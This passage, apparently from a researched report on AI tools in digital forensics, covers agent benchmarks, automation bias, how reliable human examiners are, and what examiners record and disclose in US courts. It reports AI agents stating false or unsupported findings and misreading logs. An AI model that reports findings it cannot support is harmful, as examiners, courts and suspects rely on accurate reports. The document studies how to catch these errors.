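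Camel came third. Its model writes short forensic programs and runs them in a closed-off environment, rather than choosing from a fixed set of commands. Camel links each finding to the exact command that produced it, so an examiner can rerun the script, though this would repeat any mistake in it.

SANS concluded that these protections "effectively ruled out" fabrication. They make it hard for an agent to cite a tool run that never happened, but an agent can still cite a real run and misunderstand its output. Mulder's own results contain such errors.

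On the tool's release page, *mulder*, Evans reports tests on a NIST practice case about stolen company data, which has a published answer key of 20 items. "Evidence found" means Mulder found at least related evidence for an item, and "exact fact" means it gave the precise serial number, filename, time or count. Evans ran each model three times and reported the median.

| Model running Mulder | Evidence found | Exact fact | Contradicted by the key | Minutes per run |
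|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 45% | 10% | 68–79 |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 35% | 20% | 52–70 |
| GLM-5 | 75% | 20% | 20% | 60–63 |

With its best model, Mulder found evidence related to 19 of the 20 items but stated only nine of them exactly. It could lead an examiner to a USB drive, for example, but give the wrong serial number. The table may also undercount false claims, because it includes only those that the answer key contradicts and omits any invented claims about things the key doesn't cover.

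The developer produced these scores for one old practice case, and its published answers may have been in the models' training data. But Evans published every report and scorecard, so others can check the scores. They are more informative than most of the judges' praise.

Luke Pearson, one of the judges, ran Mulder on a test disk image and reported that it identified 119 of 143 artifacts of compromise, or 83%. He gave no figure for false claims. Another judge credited the fifth-placed entry, Protocol SIFT++, with perfect scores on a different public practice case. Protocol SIFT++ has a second agent, called the Skeptic, that reruns the tools to try to disprove the first agent's findings, and the entry withdrew an earlier claim to have found a rootkit, a type of hidden malware. The perfect scores are encouraging, but they come from one case with a public answer key.

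SANS presents the amount of work as an achievement too. In one run, Mulder made 773 tool calls across 11 systems and 120 gigabytes of evidence, which SANS calls weeks of work for an analyst. Evans lists an investigation of the same size that took 1,508 calls and 336 minutes. These figures don't measure how many of the agent's findings were right.

### Triage, conclusions and newer models

SANS recommends AI for triage but does not let it validate findings or decide who was responsible for an action. Four of the tests can be used to compare how well AI finds evidence with how well it states what that evidence shows.

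| Test | Model | Locating evidence | Stating what it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begimher and colleagues | Unnamed | Recognised 97.1% of attacks | Made at most 41.9% of the deeper findings |
| *mulder* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Found evidence for 95% of items | Gave the exact fact for 45% |
| Das and colleagues, first phone | Qwen3-235B | Included all 27 key facts | 13% of statements unsupported |
| Yun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Found every record containing the value | Unsupported answers in 26 of 28 cases |

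The gap appears in all four tests, although they used different models, evidence and scoring. This supports SANS's view. But stating an exact fact is harder than finding related evidence, so people would probably show a gap too. No examiners took the tests alongside the models, so the results can't show that a person would have reached better conclusions.

The results give less support for using AI to decide what to ignore. An agent that follows alerts well but overlooks traces that set off no alert can suggest which computer to examine first. It is much less reliable for deciding which computers to skip, especially if an attacker took care not to trigger an alert.

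Models have improved quickly. Across three releases of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.7, the SecRespond detection score rose from 69.5% to 79.0% and the score for repair plans from 56.4% to 65.7%. With Mulder, Evans judged Kimi K2.5 too poor to recommend, while its successor Kimi K3 found evidence for 90% of the items. However, Kimi K2.6 wrote worse repair plans than K2.5. Developers have since released stronger models than most of those tested, so the scores probably understate what the best AI can do in December 2026.

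Better instructions can help as much as a new model. Wang and colleagues gave some models a general investigation routine, based on a security team's practice, that contained no answers to the test cases. With it, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server, probably because the model stopped looking once it had completed the routine.

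These gains weaken the case for keeping AI out of examination and analysis, where Barnhart originally wanted a complete ban. They matter less for final conclusions, because a model that finds more evidence may still answer when it should say the evidence is insufficient. Sonnet 4.6 had already found every relevant record in the bank logs, so better searching would not have prevented any of its 26 unsupported answers. To find out whether a newer model avoids this error, a laboratory would have to test it on cases with a necessary record removed and count how often it still answers.

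## Can human oversight catch AI's mistakes?

People catch some of AI's mistakes. How many they catch depends on their experience, the time they have and whether they form their own view before seeing AI's answer. They are less likely to notice evidence that AI left out, so a laboratory can follow SANS's rules on human oversight and still miss errors.

### What SANS asks of the human

Barnhart told Digital Forensics Now that the human's job is to start the task, look at the output and approve it. If they don't recognise something, they try another tool, ask another person or recreate the data.

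Reviewers also need to know enough to recognise when AI is wrong. In TechRadar, Barnhart says the greatest risk is using AI without that foundational knowledge. She finds that a model sometimes apologises when she challenges it and sometimes insists on its answer. Neither reaction shows who is right, so she advises people to keep challenging the model and then find the answer themselves.

Human oversight is commonly described in two ways. A "human in the loop" approves each step before it takes effect, as participants did at the SANS workshop in Melbourne. A "human on the loop" supervises while the system works by itself, and has to notice that something has gone wrong before intervening. For example, a manager might let an agent isolate laptops overnight and read the log in the morning.

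Barnhart said people fought her over the two phrases, and that she answered, "we just need human". Some objected that there would be no point in using AI if the guide demanded a human too often. She replied that this was the point, because AI is "not your easy button". She is describing the job of a human in the loop.

That suits an examiner with one phone and a few dozen findings, but responders may face far more decisions. In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a SANS research paper on security operations centres (the teams that watch for attacks), Fuchs (2026) puts the load at more than 3,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, reading 3,000 alerts would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Looser oversight of an AI system is easier to defend for those alerts, because they would otherwise get no review at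 all.

### When people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An examiner who copies a false date from an AI report makes an error of commission, and one who never opens an unflagged laptop may make an error of omission.

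*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
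|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of its ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not show how the groups would have done without a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The researchers also wrote the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often. Rarer mistakes could be harder to catch, though, because a long run of correct answers gives people a reason to stop checking.

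Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper reports a bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases in which it was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but when experts made them under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

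*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy tasks, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. Students gained almost as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost 9.6 points from incorrect feedback. On these figures, AI would improve the whole group's accuracy unless it was wrong at least about 74% of the time. AI can therefore improve accuracy on average even when it causes automation bias.

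These rates come from medicine and military training, and they vary too much to predict how often a forensic examiner would accept a false finding. There is also evidence that the problem is milder among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their own jobs. The mammogram experiment is an exception, since rating mammograms is ordinary work for a radiologist.

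A fingerprint examiner can search a database that returns a list of similar prints, with the closest match first. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled that list. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. A triage tool that ranks laptops could direct an examiner's attention in the same way, even if the ranking is poor.

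### How checking becomes a habit people drop

Security staff worry more about over-relying on AI than about AI's own errors. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. In almost every interview, over-reliance received the highest rating of five LLM risks, which included hallucination and data leaks. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify an LLM's output.

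One manager described how this happens. People find that an LLM works in daily life, so they use it for security, and it works there too. Then they skip a review because that is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the LLM is making more and more of the decisions without anyone having chosen that. Other participants blamed time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and the logical explanations an LLM can give for wrong answers. The interviews show what practitioners fear and have seen, but do not measure how often it happens.

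Most participants wanted LLMs to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. That protects against missed attacks, but it adds to the false alarms that already exhaust analysts, and exhaustion was one of their reasons for accepting an LLM's answer without checking it.

An AI's explanation of its answer is an unreliable safeguard. According to *Trusting the Tool*, it can increase over-reliance, but reduces it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, adds that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. A forensic examiner is therefore probably most likely to trust AI on an unfamiliar file format, which is where the drone entry in the Sleuth Kit Labs competition went wrong. This is another reason to prefer a source to an explanation.

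Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. In the New York case, the examiner could read the browser record and write down what it shows before reading the AI's account of it. This takes time and does not work everywhere. For example, the tool's ranking of the 40 laptops would be no use to an examiner who had to judge them all before seeing it.

Analysts can also work with the AI from the start. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes research by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that an LLM wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the LLM worked together, the analysts had less work and the summaries were more readable and consistent, though a readable, consistent summary can still be wrong.

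### How reliable examiners are without AI

Human oversight is only as reliable as the people doing it, and digital forensic examiners disagree more than outsiders might expect. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested this in a 2021 study, summarised in Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. They gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file and a story about a leak of confidential information. The examiners worked alone, and the researchers counted how many of 11 chosen traces each one reported.

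Finding the traces took only basic skills, according to Bastian in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, but none of the examiners found all 11. About two-thirds found between five and eight, about a quarter found four or fewer, and the best 8% found up to ten.

Sunde and Dror also varied what the examiners knew about the suspect. A control group received only the story. A second group, which received information suggesting that the suspect was innocent, found the fewest traces. A third group learned that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, a weak hint of guilt, and found significantly more. Oddly, examiners who heard that the suspect had confessed found about as many as the control group.

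Even examiners with the same information were inconsistent with one another. The highest agreement score for any group was 0.51, on a scale where 0.80 or more counts as strong agreement and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. Agreement was also low on what the traces meant and what conclusions followed.

The experiment did not involve AI, so it can't show whether AI would have done better. But it suggests that letting AI write the report first is risky. If a hint about a wage dispute can change how much an examiner finds, a finished report that names the employee probably can too.

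It also suggests that an examiner and an AI system will find more if they search separately than if the examiner only reviews the AI's list. Suppose each finds 60% of the relevant traces, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If they search separately, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. If the examiner only reviews the AI's list, they find at most 60%, however carefully the examiner reads it.

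Human colleagues have the same limitation when they review each other's reports. For *Evaluating the scope of peer review in digital Forensics*, Bauge, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 113 practitioners and managers in Norway and the UK in 2022 and 2023, using a scale with seven levels of review. The first three levels cover administration, spelling and clarity. At the fourth, the reviewer considers whether the report's logic is sound, still without opening the evidence. At the fifth and sixth, the reviewer verifies some or all of the findings with another tool or method. Reviewers have a good chance of finding what the first examiner missed only at the seventh level, where a second examiner searches the whole data set again.

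Most reviews stayed at the first four levels. About 10% of UK managers and 5% of Norwegian managers said most or all cases had some findings verified, though only 22 managers answered that question. In Norway, 59% of respondents disagreed that they had enough time for quality control. A laboratory that struggles to verify one examiner's findings will find it harder to keep up with an AI system that produces findings faster.

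### The double-standard objection

Magnet Forensics uses human error as an argument for AI. In *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans*, Epstein points out that nobody expects two investigators to return identical results from the same data. He says courts ask human experts about their training in general terms but ask detailed questions about an AI's source code and training data. In *Why human validation matters*, Saliba similarly asks whether people are willing to scrutinise human decisions as closely as AI's.

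Both men have a commercial interest in the answer. Epstein works for Magnet, and Saliba founded the company and sits on its board. Magnet also paid for an article, *AI in digital forensics*, that presented its views to police officers. Sunde and Dror's results still support much of the objection. But they had also tested how much of the relevant evidence humans find, which contradicts Epstein's claim that there is "simply no research or testing" on this.

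The usual reply is that a lawyer can question an examiner about what she looked at and why she ruled out other explanations, and that a careless examiner can lose her reputation. Barnhart could explain the test behind her opinion on the note in the arson case. An LLM can also give reasons when asked, but they may be unrelated to how it reached its answer. Saliba himself accepts this difference and lists being accountable in court among the things humans do better.

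Accountability is a good reason to have a person answer for the conclusion, but it doesn't make that person accurate. The 53 examiners were professionals too, and they still missed traces. Accountability may also weaken when AI does part of the work. Some participants in Thurner and colleagues' study said analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI system. An examiner who only approved a report can say little when a lawyer asks how she knows it is true.

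AI's mistakes can also affect more cases than one examiner's. If a popular model is wrong about how Chrome synchronises its history, the same mistake may appear in every laboratory that uses it, while an examiner with the same misunderstanding affects her own cases. People spread errors too, and *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* describes how a small bias early in an investigation can grow as it passes from one person to the next.

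Epstein's objection best supports testing people more, rather than testing AI less. The useful comparison is between examiners with and without AI on the same evidence. AI can be worth using even if it makes mistakes, provided examiners who have it find more and report fewer falsehoods.

### When checking costs more than AI saves

Suppose an examiner needs ten hours to examine a phone by hand, which includes reading the records behind each finding as she goes. With AI she has a draft with 30 findings after six hours, a saving of 240 minutes. She then has to check them. A true finding takes five minutes to confirm. A false one takes 30 minutes, because she has to establish that nothing else in the data supports it. If p is the share of findings that are false, the checking takes

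30 × (5 × (1 − p) + 30 × p) = 150 + 750p minutes

| False findings in the draft | Time spent checking | Result compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 150 minutes | Saves 90 minutes |
| 3 of 30 | 225 minutes | Saves 15 minutes |
| 6 of 30 | 300 minutes | Loses 60 minutes |
| 9 of 30 | 375 minutes | Loses 135 minutes |

AI stops saving time when about 12% of its findings are false. Das and colleagues found that 28% of statements were unsupported or contradicted. At that rate, the examiner would lose two hours, though a better model could make few enough errors to save her time, as in the top rows of the table.

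False findings take longer because they send people in the wrong direction. In *AI can help in DFIR, but it cannot replace investigator judgement*, Williams (2026) gave an LLM the event logs from a practice case. The attacker had switched on OpenSSH, a remote-access program, to get back in later, and had created a new administrator account. The LLM classified the SSH commands as benign, treated the new account as routine, and suggested that the attacker had probably used a different remote-access method. An investigator who trusted it would have searched for traces of the wrong method first. This was a single exercise, and Williams chose it because it contained misleading artifacts.

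*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a more favourable result, which Microsoft reported from a 2023 trial of its own product. With AI, 149 novice analysts worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate. If "25.9% faster" means they took about a quarter less time, AI would save about two and a half hours on a ten-hour job. That saving already accounts for any checking the novices chose to do. Spread across a report with 30 findings, it would leave about five minutes per finding for any further checks that SANS's rules require.

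The calculation also leaves out any evidence the AI missed. To look for it, the examiner would have to search the phone again by hand, which would cancel the time saved. AI therefore saves time only if the laboratory accepts that some evidence will go unfound. Laboratories already accept this from human examiners, but they should not describe a review that doesn't look for missed evidence as a check on everything the AI did.

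### Small laboratories and new examiners

An examiner who spent one minute on each finding instead of five or 30 would finish the checks in half an hour. A manager who counts completed phones would see the AI saving three and a half hours and might expect the same next time. Barnhart told Digital Forensics Now that small agencies face this kind of pressure from their superiors. She said AI would speed up their work, but "not accurately".

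Human oversight is hardest in a laboratory with one examiner. Barnhart called that situation a nightmare even without AI, because nobody can review the work and the examiner is a "single point of failure". SANS's instruction to ask another human is of limited use to an examiner with no colleagues. A neighbouring laboratory could review the most important findings, provided the law lets the two share evidence.

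The guides are meant for trained people, but Barnhart says younger examiners have told her they can take only two days away for training. Someone once told her that only 5% of the field work as thoroughly as she does and that the others don't want to, and she answered that they need to. The framework's safeguards depend on a reviewer like her, and many laboratories may not have one.

AI could make such people rarer. Barnhart's first boss made her work with a disk editor, a program that shows the raw contents of a drive, before he let her use EnCase. She says that training taught her how to think about a case. A beginner who starts with AI's answers may never get this practice. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that skills would erode, as map reading has, until a team could no longer work without an LLM.

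Thurner and colleagues also found that practitioners' expectations conflict. Some said that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's errors, while others thought LLMs were most useful to junior staff. Wrong feedback reduced the radiography students' accuracy twice as much as that of the group as a whole, which suggests the first view deserves more weight. But a security manager in the same interviews said an LLM training system had made it much faster to onboard new employees. A laboratory could use AI to explain artifacts to beginners and still have them work their first practice cases without it.

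### When approval becomes a formality

A written rule that a human must approve every finding may reassure managers and courts more than it should. Barnhart's interviewers raised this worry about the posters. Marshall (2022) had already argued in *Digital Evidence Regulation* that the rules for testing forensic methods in England and Wales may be giving a false sense of assurance about technical requirements. Bauge and colleagues gave a similar warning about peer review that examines only the report.

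It is hard to show afterwards that someone approved a finding because the AI suggested it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that one decision is rarely enough to prove a psychological bias, and that recreating the conditions as an experiment would be expensive. The paper suggests checking the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. If a log shows 30 approvals in four minutes, the examiner could not have read 30 source files properly. Slow approvals are weaker evidence of attention, because the examiner may have spent the time on something else.

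A laboratory can learn more by testing its reviewers. Sunde and Dror recommend blind proficiency tests, in which examiners work on fake cases without knowing they are fake. A supervisor could take a practice phone with known contents, add false findings to the AI's report, delete some true ones and count how many of these changes the reviewer notices. The test needs a fair number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still be missing up to about a quarter of such errors in general, at the 95% upper bound. Catching 30 out of 30 would lower that bound to about 10%.

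## What must examiners record and disclose for court?

Examiners should record which AI tool they used, what they asked it, what it answered and how a person checked the answer. SANS asks for only part of this, and US courts may want more. In November 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring one side in a lawsuit to disclose the prompts (questions and instructions) that its expert's team had given an AI model.

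According to SANS's article in The Hacker News, examiners who use a forensic product with built-in AI need only name the product, because opposing experts can research how it uses AI. For a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, SANS requires examiners to record the exact version.

Examiners need to record versions because AI changes faster than cases reach court. The article's SANS author describes a case in which no tool existed to help with the log files when investigators collected them. By the time the author testified two years later, the technology had advanced considerably. An opposing lawyer could ask why an examiner missed something that a current tool finds in minutes, and a record of what was possible at the time would help the examiner answer.

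### Is the product's name enough?

The rule for built-in AI is too loose. A vendor can replace the model inside a product, and if the model runs on the vendor's servers, the examiner may not notice. Suppose the forensic product in the New York case used one model in April 2026 and switched to another in June. An opposing expert who looks up the product in 2028 could test the wrong model. Recording the product's version number solves this only if the vendor ties each release to one model.

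Barnhart's question about which program versions Protocol SIFT used supports a stricter rule. A laboratory can ask its vendor for the version of a built-in model and record the answer with the date of use. If the vendor won't say, the examiner should record that too and expect a question about it in court.

### Which prompts to keep

Barnhart told Digital Forensics Now that examiners have to provide the prompt that produced a reported result, along with the tool versions. She thinks no one could hope to reproduce the result without them. She would let each laboratory decide how to handle intermediate prompts, such as one that misspells a name.

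She also explained why a laboratory might prefer to keep fewer records. One laboratory where she worked had a policy of tracking nothing. Some forensic software logged every click, and the laboratory worried that the other side could obtain the log and use an examiner's fumbled searches to make the firm look incompetent.

One of her interviewers wanted a fuller record. A warrant may limit what an examiner can look for, and the interviewer thought the other side should be able to find out if the examiner asked a model about something outside those limits. A log with only the final prompt would omit an earlier improper question.

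Intermediate prompts also show how many attempts an answer took. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" 10% of the time when asked whether an employee destroyed records. If the examiner asks five times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "yes" is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

An examiner who reported only the prompt that produced the "yes" would be following Barnhart's rule, but the other side would never learn about the four answers that contradicted it.

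The interviewers also distinguished documenting AI use in the case file from disclosing it to the other side. They said the version of the guide they had seen mentioned only documentation. A laboratory could therefore follow that version by keeping a complete log without sharing it with the other side, unless the law requires disclosure. Barnhart told the interviewers that disclosure had come up, and gave her view on prompts as a personal opinion.

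### A court orders an expert's prompts

The November ruling came in a pollution lawsuit that the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, brought against Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. The foundation's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, worked with a research assistant who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out potentially relevant documents from those the defendants supplied. She testified that she used AI "as a sieve", and the defendants wanted to see the prompts.

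The foundation replied that Oreskes had used only search terms, which it had already handed over. But according to the law firm Alston & Bird, the assistant had referred to prompts in a sworn declaration and had not kept a complete log of prompts and outputs. On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts or queries that Oreskes or her team had used in producing her report. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) gives his reasoning. An expert's method is open to discovery, the exchange of information before trial, and narrowing down the documents was part of her method. The two sides had agreed to protect each other's expert "notes, drafts, or communications", but he did not think this clearly covered prompts.

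Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that District Judge Vernon Oliver rejected all the foundation's objections and added a second reason for disclosure. Prompts that determine which documents an expert reviews are part of the basis for her opinions, and federal rules already require her report to disclose that basis. The foundation has until 18 December to comply. It could face sanctions if it claims after a diligent search that it has nothing more and that proves false.

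The AI in this case did work much like triage, a task for which SANS recommends AI. Under the Connecticut judges' reasoning, the other side could ask how AI selected what the examiner looked at, even if the report contains only findings that a person has confirmed. Examiners may therefore need to record their triage prompts.

The order also goes further than Barnhart's rule because it covers prompts used in producing the report, without being limited to the final ones. However, National Law Review's *The New Litigation Metadata* points out that it does not require disclosure of every AI output. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) warned that parties may demand whole chat histories, and that courts still lack a clear way to separate an expert's method from discarded research.

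Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and only a handful had addressed experts' prompts by late October, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Oreskes is a historian in a civil case, and disclosure works differently in criminal cases. The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the defendant. If a model suggested that someone else had used a suspect's laptop and the examiner deleted that answer, the prosecution might withhold such evidence without knowing it existed.

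A Texas lawsuit over a 2020 factory explosion shows how damaging a chat history can be. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), an engineer 3M had hired as an expert handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during pre-trial questioning, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him about his use of AI at trial, and the jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault. Nobody can tell how much the chats influenced the verdict. But the request suggests he began with the conclusion, so it would have been worth asking about even if none of the answer had reached his report.

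### A sample record

The record below covers the AI finding in the New York case. The product and the details of the run are invented.

| Entry | What the examiner records |
|---|---|
| Authority | The company's written permission to search its laptop for activity from January to March 2026 |
| Evidence | Disk copy, item 4, with its full SHA-256 hash, which matched the acquisition hash before analysis |
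| Data given to AI | Chrome's History file from item 4, with a separate hash |
| Product | CaseReader 8.2, with its AI assistant switched on |
| Model | Exact name and version, confirmed in writing by the vendor |
| Where it ran | The laboratory's own server, with no internet connection |
| Settings | Temperature 0, random seed 17; the vendor would not supply the assistant's built-in instructions |
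| Prompt | "List every visit to a page about deleting audit logs and cite the record." |
| Time of run | 9 April 2026, 10:32 in New York |
| Output | Full text saved and hashed; it reports a visit at 21:14 on 3 March with 97% confidence |
| Other prompts | Six, saved with their answers in the attached log |
| Human check | Database record read directly: the time is 21:14 UTC, or 16:14 in New York. The company's network logs show no request for the page. In a test, a visit synced from a phone left a similar record |
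| Finding reported | The laptop's Chrome history lists the visit, but this does not establish that anyone opened the page on the laptop |
| Responsible person | Examiner's name, with the date and length of the check |

The corrected finding is much weaker than the AI's original statement, and the examiner should keep both. If she saved only the corrected version, an opposing expert could not see that the tool had presented a UTC time as local time. The same mistake might affect all the other timestamps the tool reported.

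The record contains the usual hash of the disk copy and a second hash that identifies the file the AI read. A hash of the AI's output makes later edits detectable, provided the laboratory stores that hash securely.

Software could fill in most of these entries automatically, but one of Barnhart's interviewers thought current products were not tracking prompts. If an examiner took five minutes to complete each record by hand, 30 findings would add 150 minutes. In the earlier phone examination example, AI saved at most 90 minutes after checking, so with these records the examination would take at least an hour longer than without AI. Examiners could save some of this time by recording only once the details that apply to the whole case, such as the model and its settings.

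*The New Litigation Metadata* suggests that before anyone uses an AI tool, lawyers, clients and experts should agree on the platform, the tasks it may do, the information it may receive and how the team will save prompts and outputs.

### Why the same prompt may give a different answer

Even with fixed settings, an opposing expert could follow this record exactly and still get a different answer. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial. An LLM's answer can depend on earlier messages in the conversation, the product's built-in instructions and any documents the software retrieved, as well as the last prompt.

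Suppose the model reports the visit in 80% of runs. If the opposing expert repeats the prompt three times, the chance that all three runs include the visit is 0.8³, or about 51%. A run that omits it would therefore be poor evidence that the examiner made up the original output. Even if all three runs include the visit, that would not show that the employee opened the page, since the model could repeat the same misreading.

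The saved output shows what the model answered on 9 April. For the finding itself, the report should rely on the History file rather than the model's answer, because another examiner can open that file and read the same record.

Barnhart acknowledged that examiners cannot always reproduce their own results. She said people still believe examiners who have experience and a good reputation. That may be enough for colleagues, but an opposing lawyer can still ask what the examiner did and why nobody can repeat it.

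### Why evidence should not go into public chatbots

Barnhart worries that people will see guidance on AI, open ChatGPT and start giving it evidence. She wants examiners to work offline in a protected environment. SANS Institute also says that models running locally on machines with no network connection can help address privacy concerns.

A suspect's phone may hold medical records, messages to a lawyer and photographs of people who have nothing to do with the case. Once an examiner sends this material to a chatbot, the chatbot's provider controls that copy. The examiner may not be able to find out who can see it or when the provider will delete it.

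The same problem can arise without anyone deliberately uploading a file. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who represented himself. Tillman let Codex, an OpenAI agent, work in a folder on his own computer that contained Airbnb's confidential files. A protective order, which restricts how the parties use such files, required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting any of the files to an AI tool. He argued that he had uploaded nothing.

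On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them. The order had required Tillman to certify that he could delete the information from the tool. He had at least a business-level account, but he admitted that he could not certify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems. Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded Airbnb its expenses for arguing the sanctions motion.

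The ruling interprets the wording of one order, but an examiner could easily make the same mistake by giving an AI agent access to a case folder. Although the files stay on the laboratory's computer, the agent may send the parts it reads to a model on someone else's server.

Examiners may have to disclose their prompts even if they used a secure AI system. The foundation in the Connecticut case said its expert's team had used a private Microsoft cloud environment and that nobody had trained outside models on the documents. The judges still ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. Confidentiality is one factor courts consider when deciding a separate question, whether AI chats are legally protected from disclosure (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

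### Daubert and Rule 702

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Supreme Court set out factors for this decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). The factors are flexible, so a method does not have to satisfy every one. The table applies them to an AI-assisted finding.

| Daubert factor | What the examiner might offer |
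|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test the method, and has | The laboratory's tool validation, plus a check of the source file that others can repeat |
| Peer review and publication | Published benchmarks, though many test other models or other kinds of evidence |
| Known or potential error rate | A rate for the same model on similar evidence, which the laboratory may have to measure itself |
| Standards that control how people use the method | The laboratory's written procedure, perhaps based on the SANS guide |
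| General acceptance in the field | Acceptance of the particular method; surveys of how many investigators use AI are weak evidence of this |

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the main requirements. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists four: the evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on enough facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the evidence more likely than not meets these requirements.

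Rule 702 applies to AI if a testifying expert uses it to reach her conclusion, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules. Suppose the examiner in the New York case testifies that she read the visit in Chrome's database. She can defend that with ordinary forensic methods, even though AI led her to the record. But if she relies on a model's output to testify that the employee was probably hiding payments, she has to defend the model's reasoning, which she may be unable to explain.

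The independent validation that SANS demands is therefore useful in court as well as in the laboratory, because it gives the examiner a conclusion she can support without the AI. Opponents can still ask her what the AI left out, and the Connecticut ruling may give them access to the prompts they need to do so.

When her interviewers raised Daubert, Barnhart replied that the person is the expert, not the tools or AI. As of June 2026, one of the interviewers had not seen a court test AI output under Daubert. Barnhart was sure AI reports had already slipped through courtrooms. If she is right, the other side may not have challenged some of them because it did not know AI had produced them, which is an argument for disclosure.

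### Proposed Rule 707

Sometimes nobody with expertise testifies about a program's output. For example, a detective might run a face-matching program and take the printed result to court without knowing how the program works. The Advisory Committee says Rule 702 does not clearly apply in this situation, so it drafted Rule 707, which would require such evidence to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony.

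The proposal has stalled. The committee published it in August 2025, took comments until February 2026, and revised the draft in May but decided against putting it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Expert panelists who addressed the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI output from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

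Critics disagree about whether courts need the rule. One witness told the committee that a search up to January 2026 found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because the witness searched only for generative AI, while the rule would also cover older systems such as face matching. Many decisions to admit evidence also never appear in a published opinion.

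The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The side offering the evidence would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice of the AI before trial.

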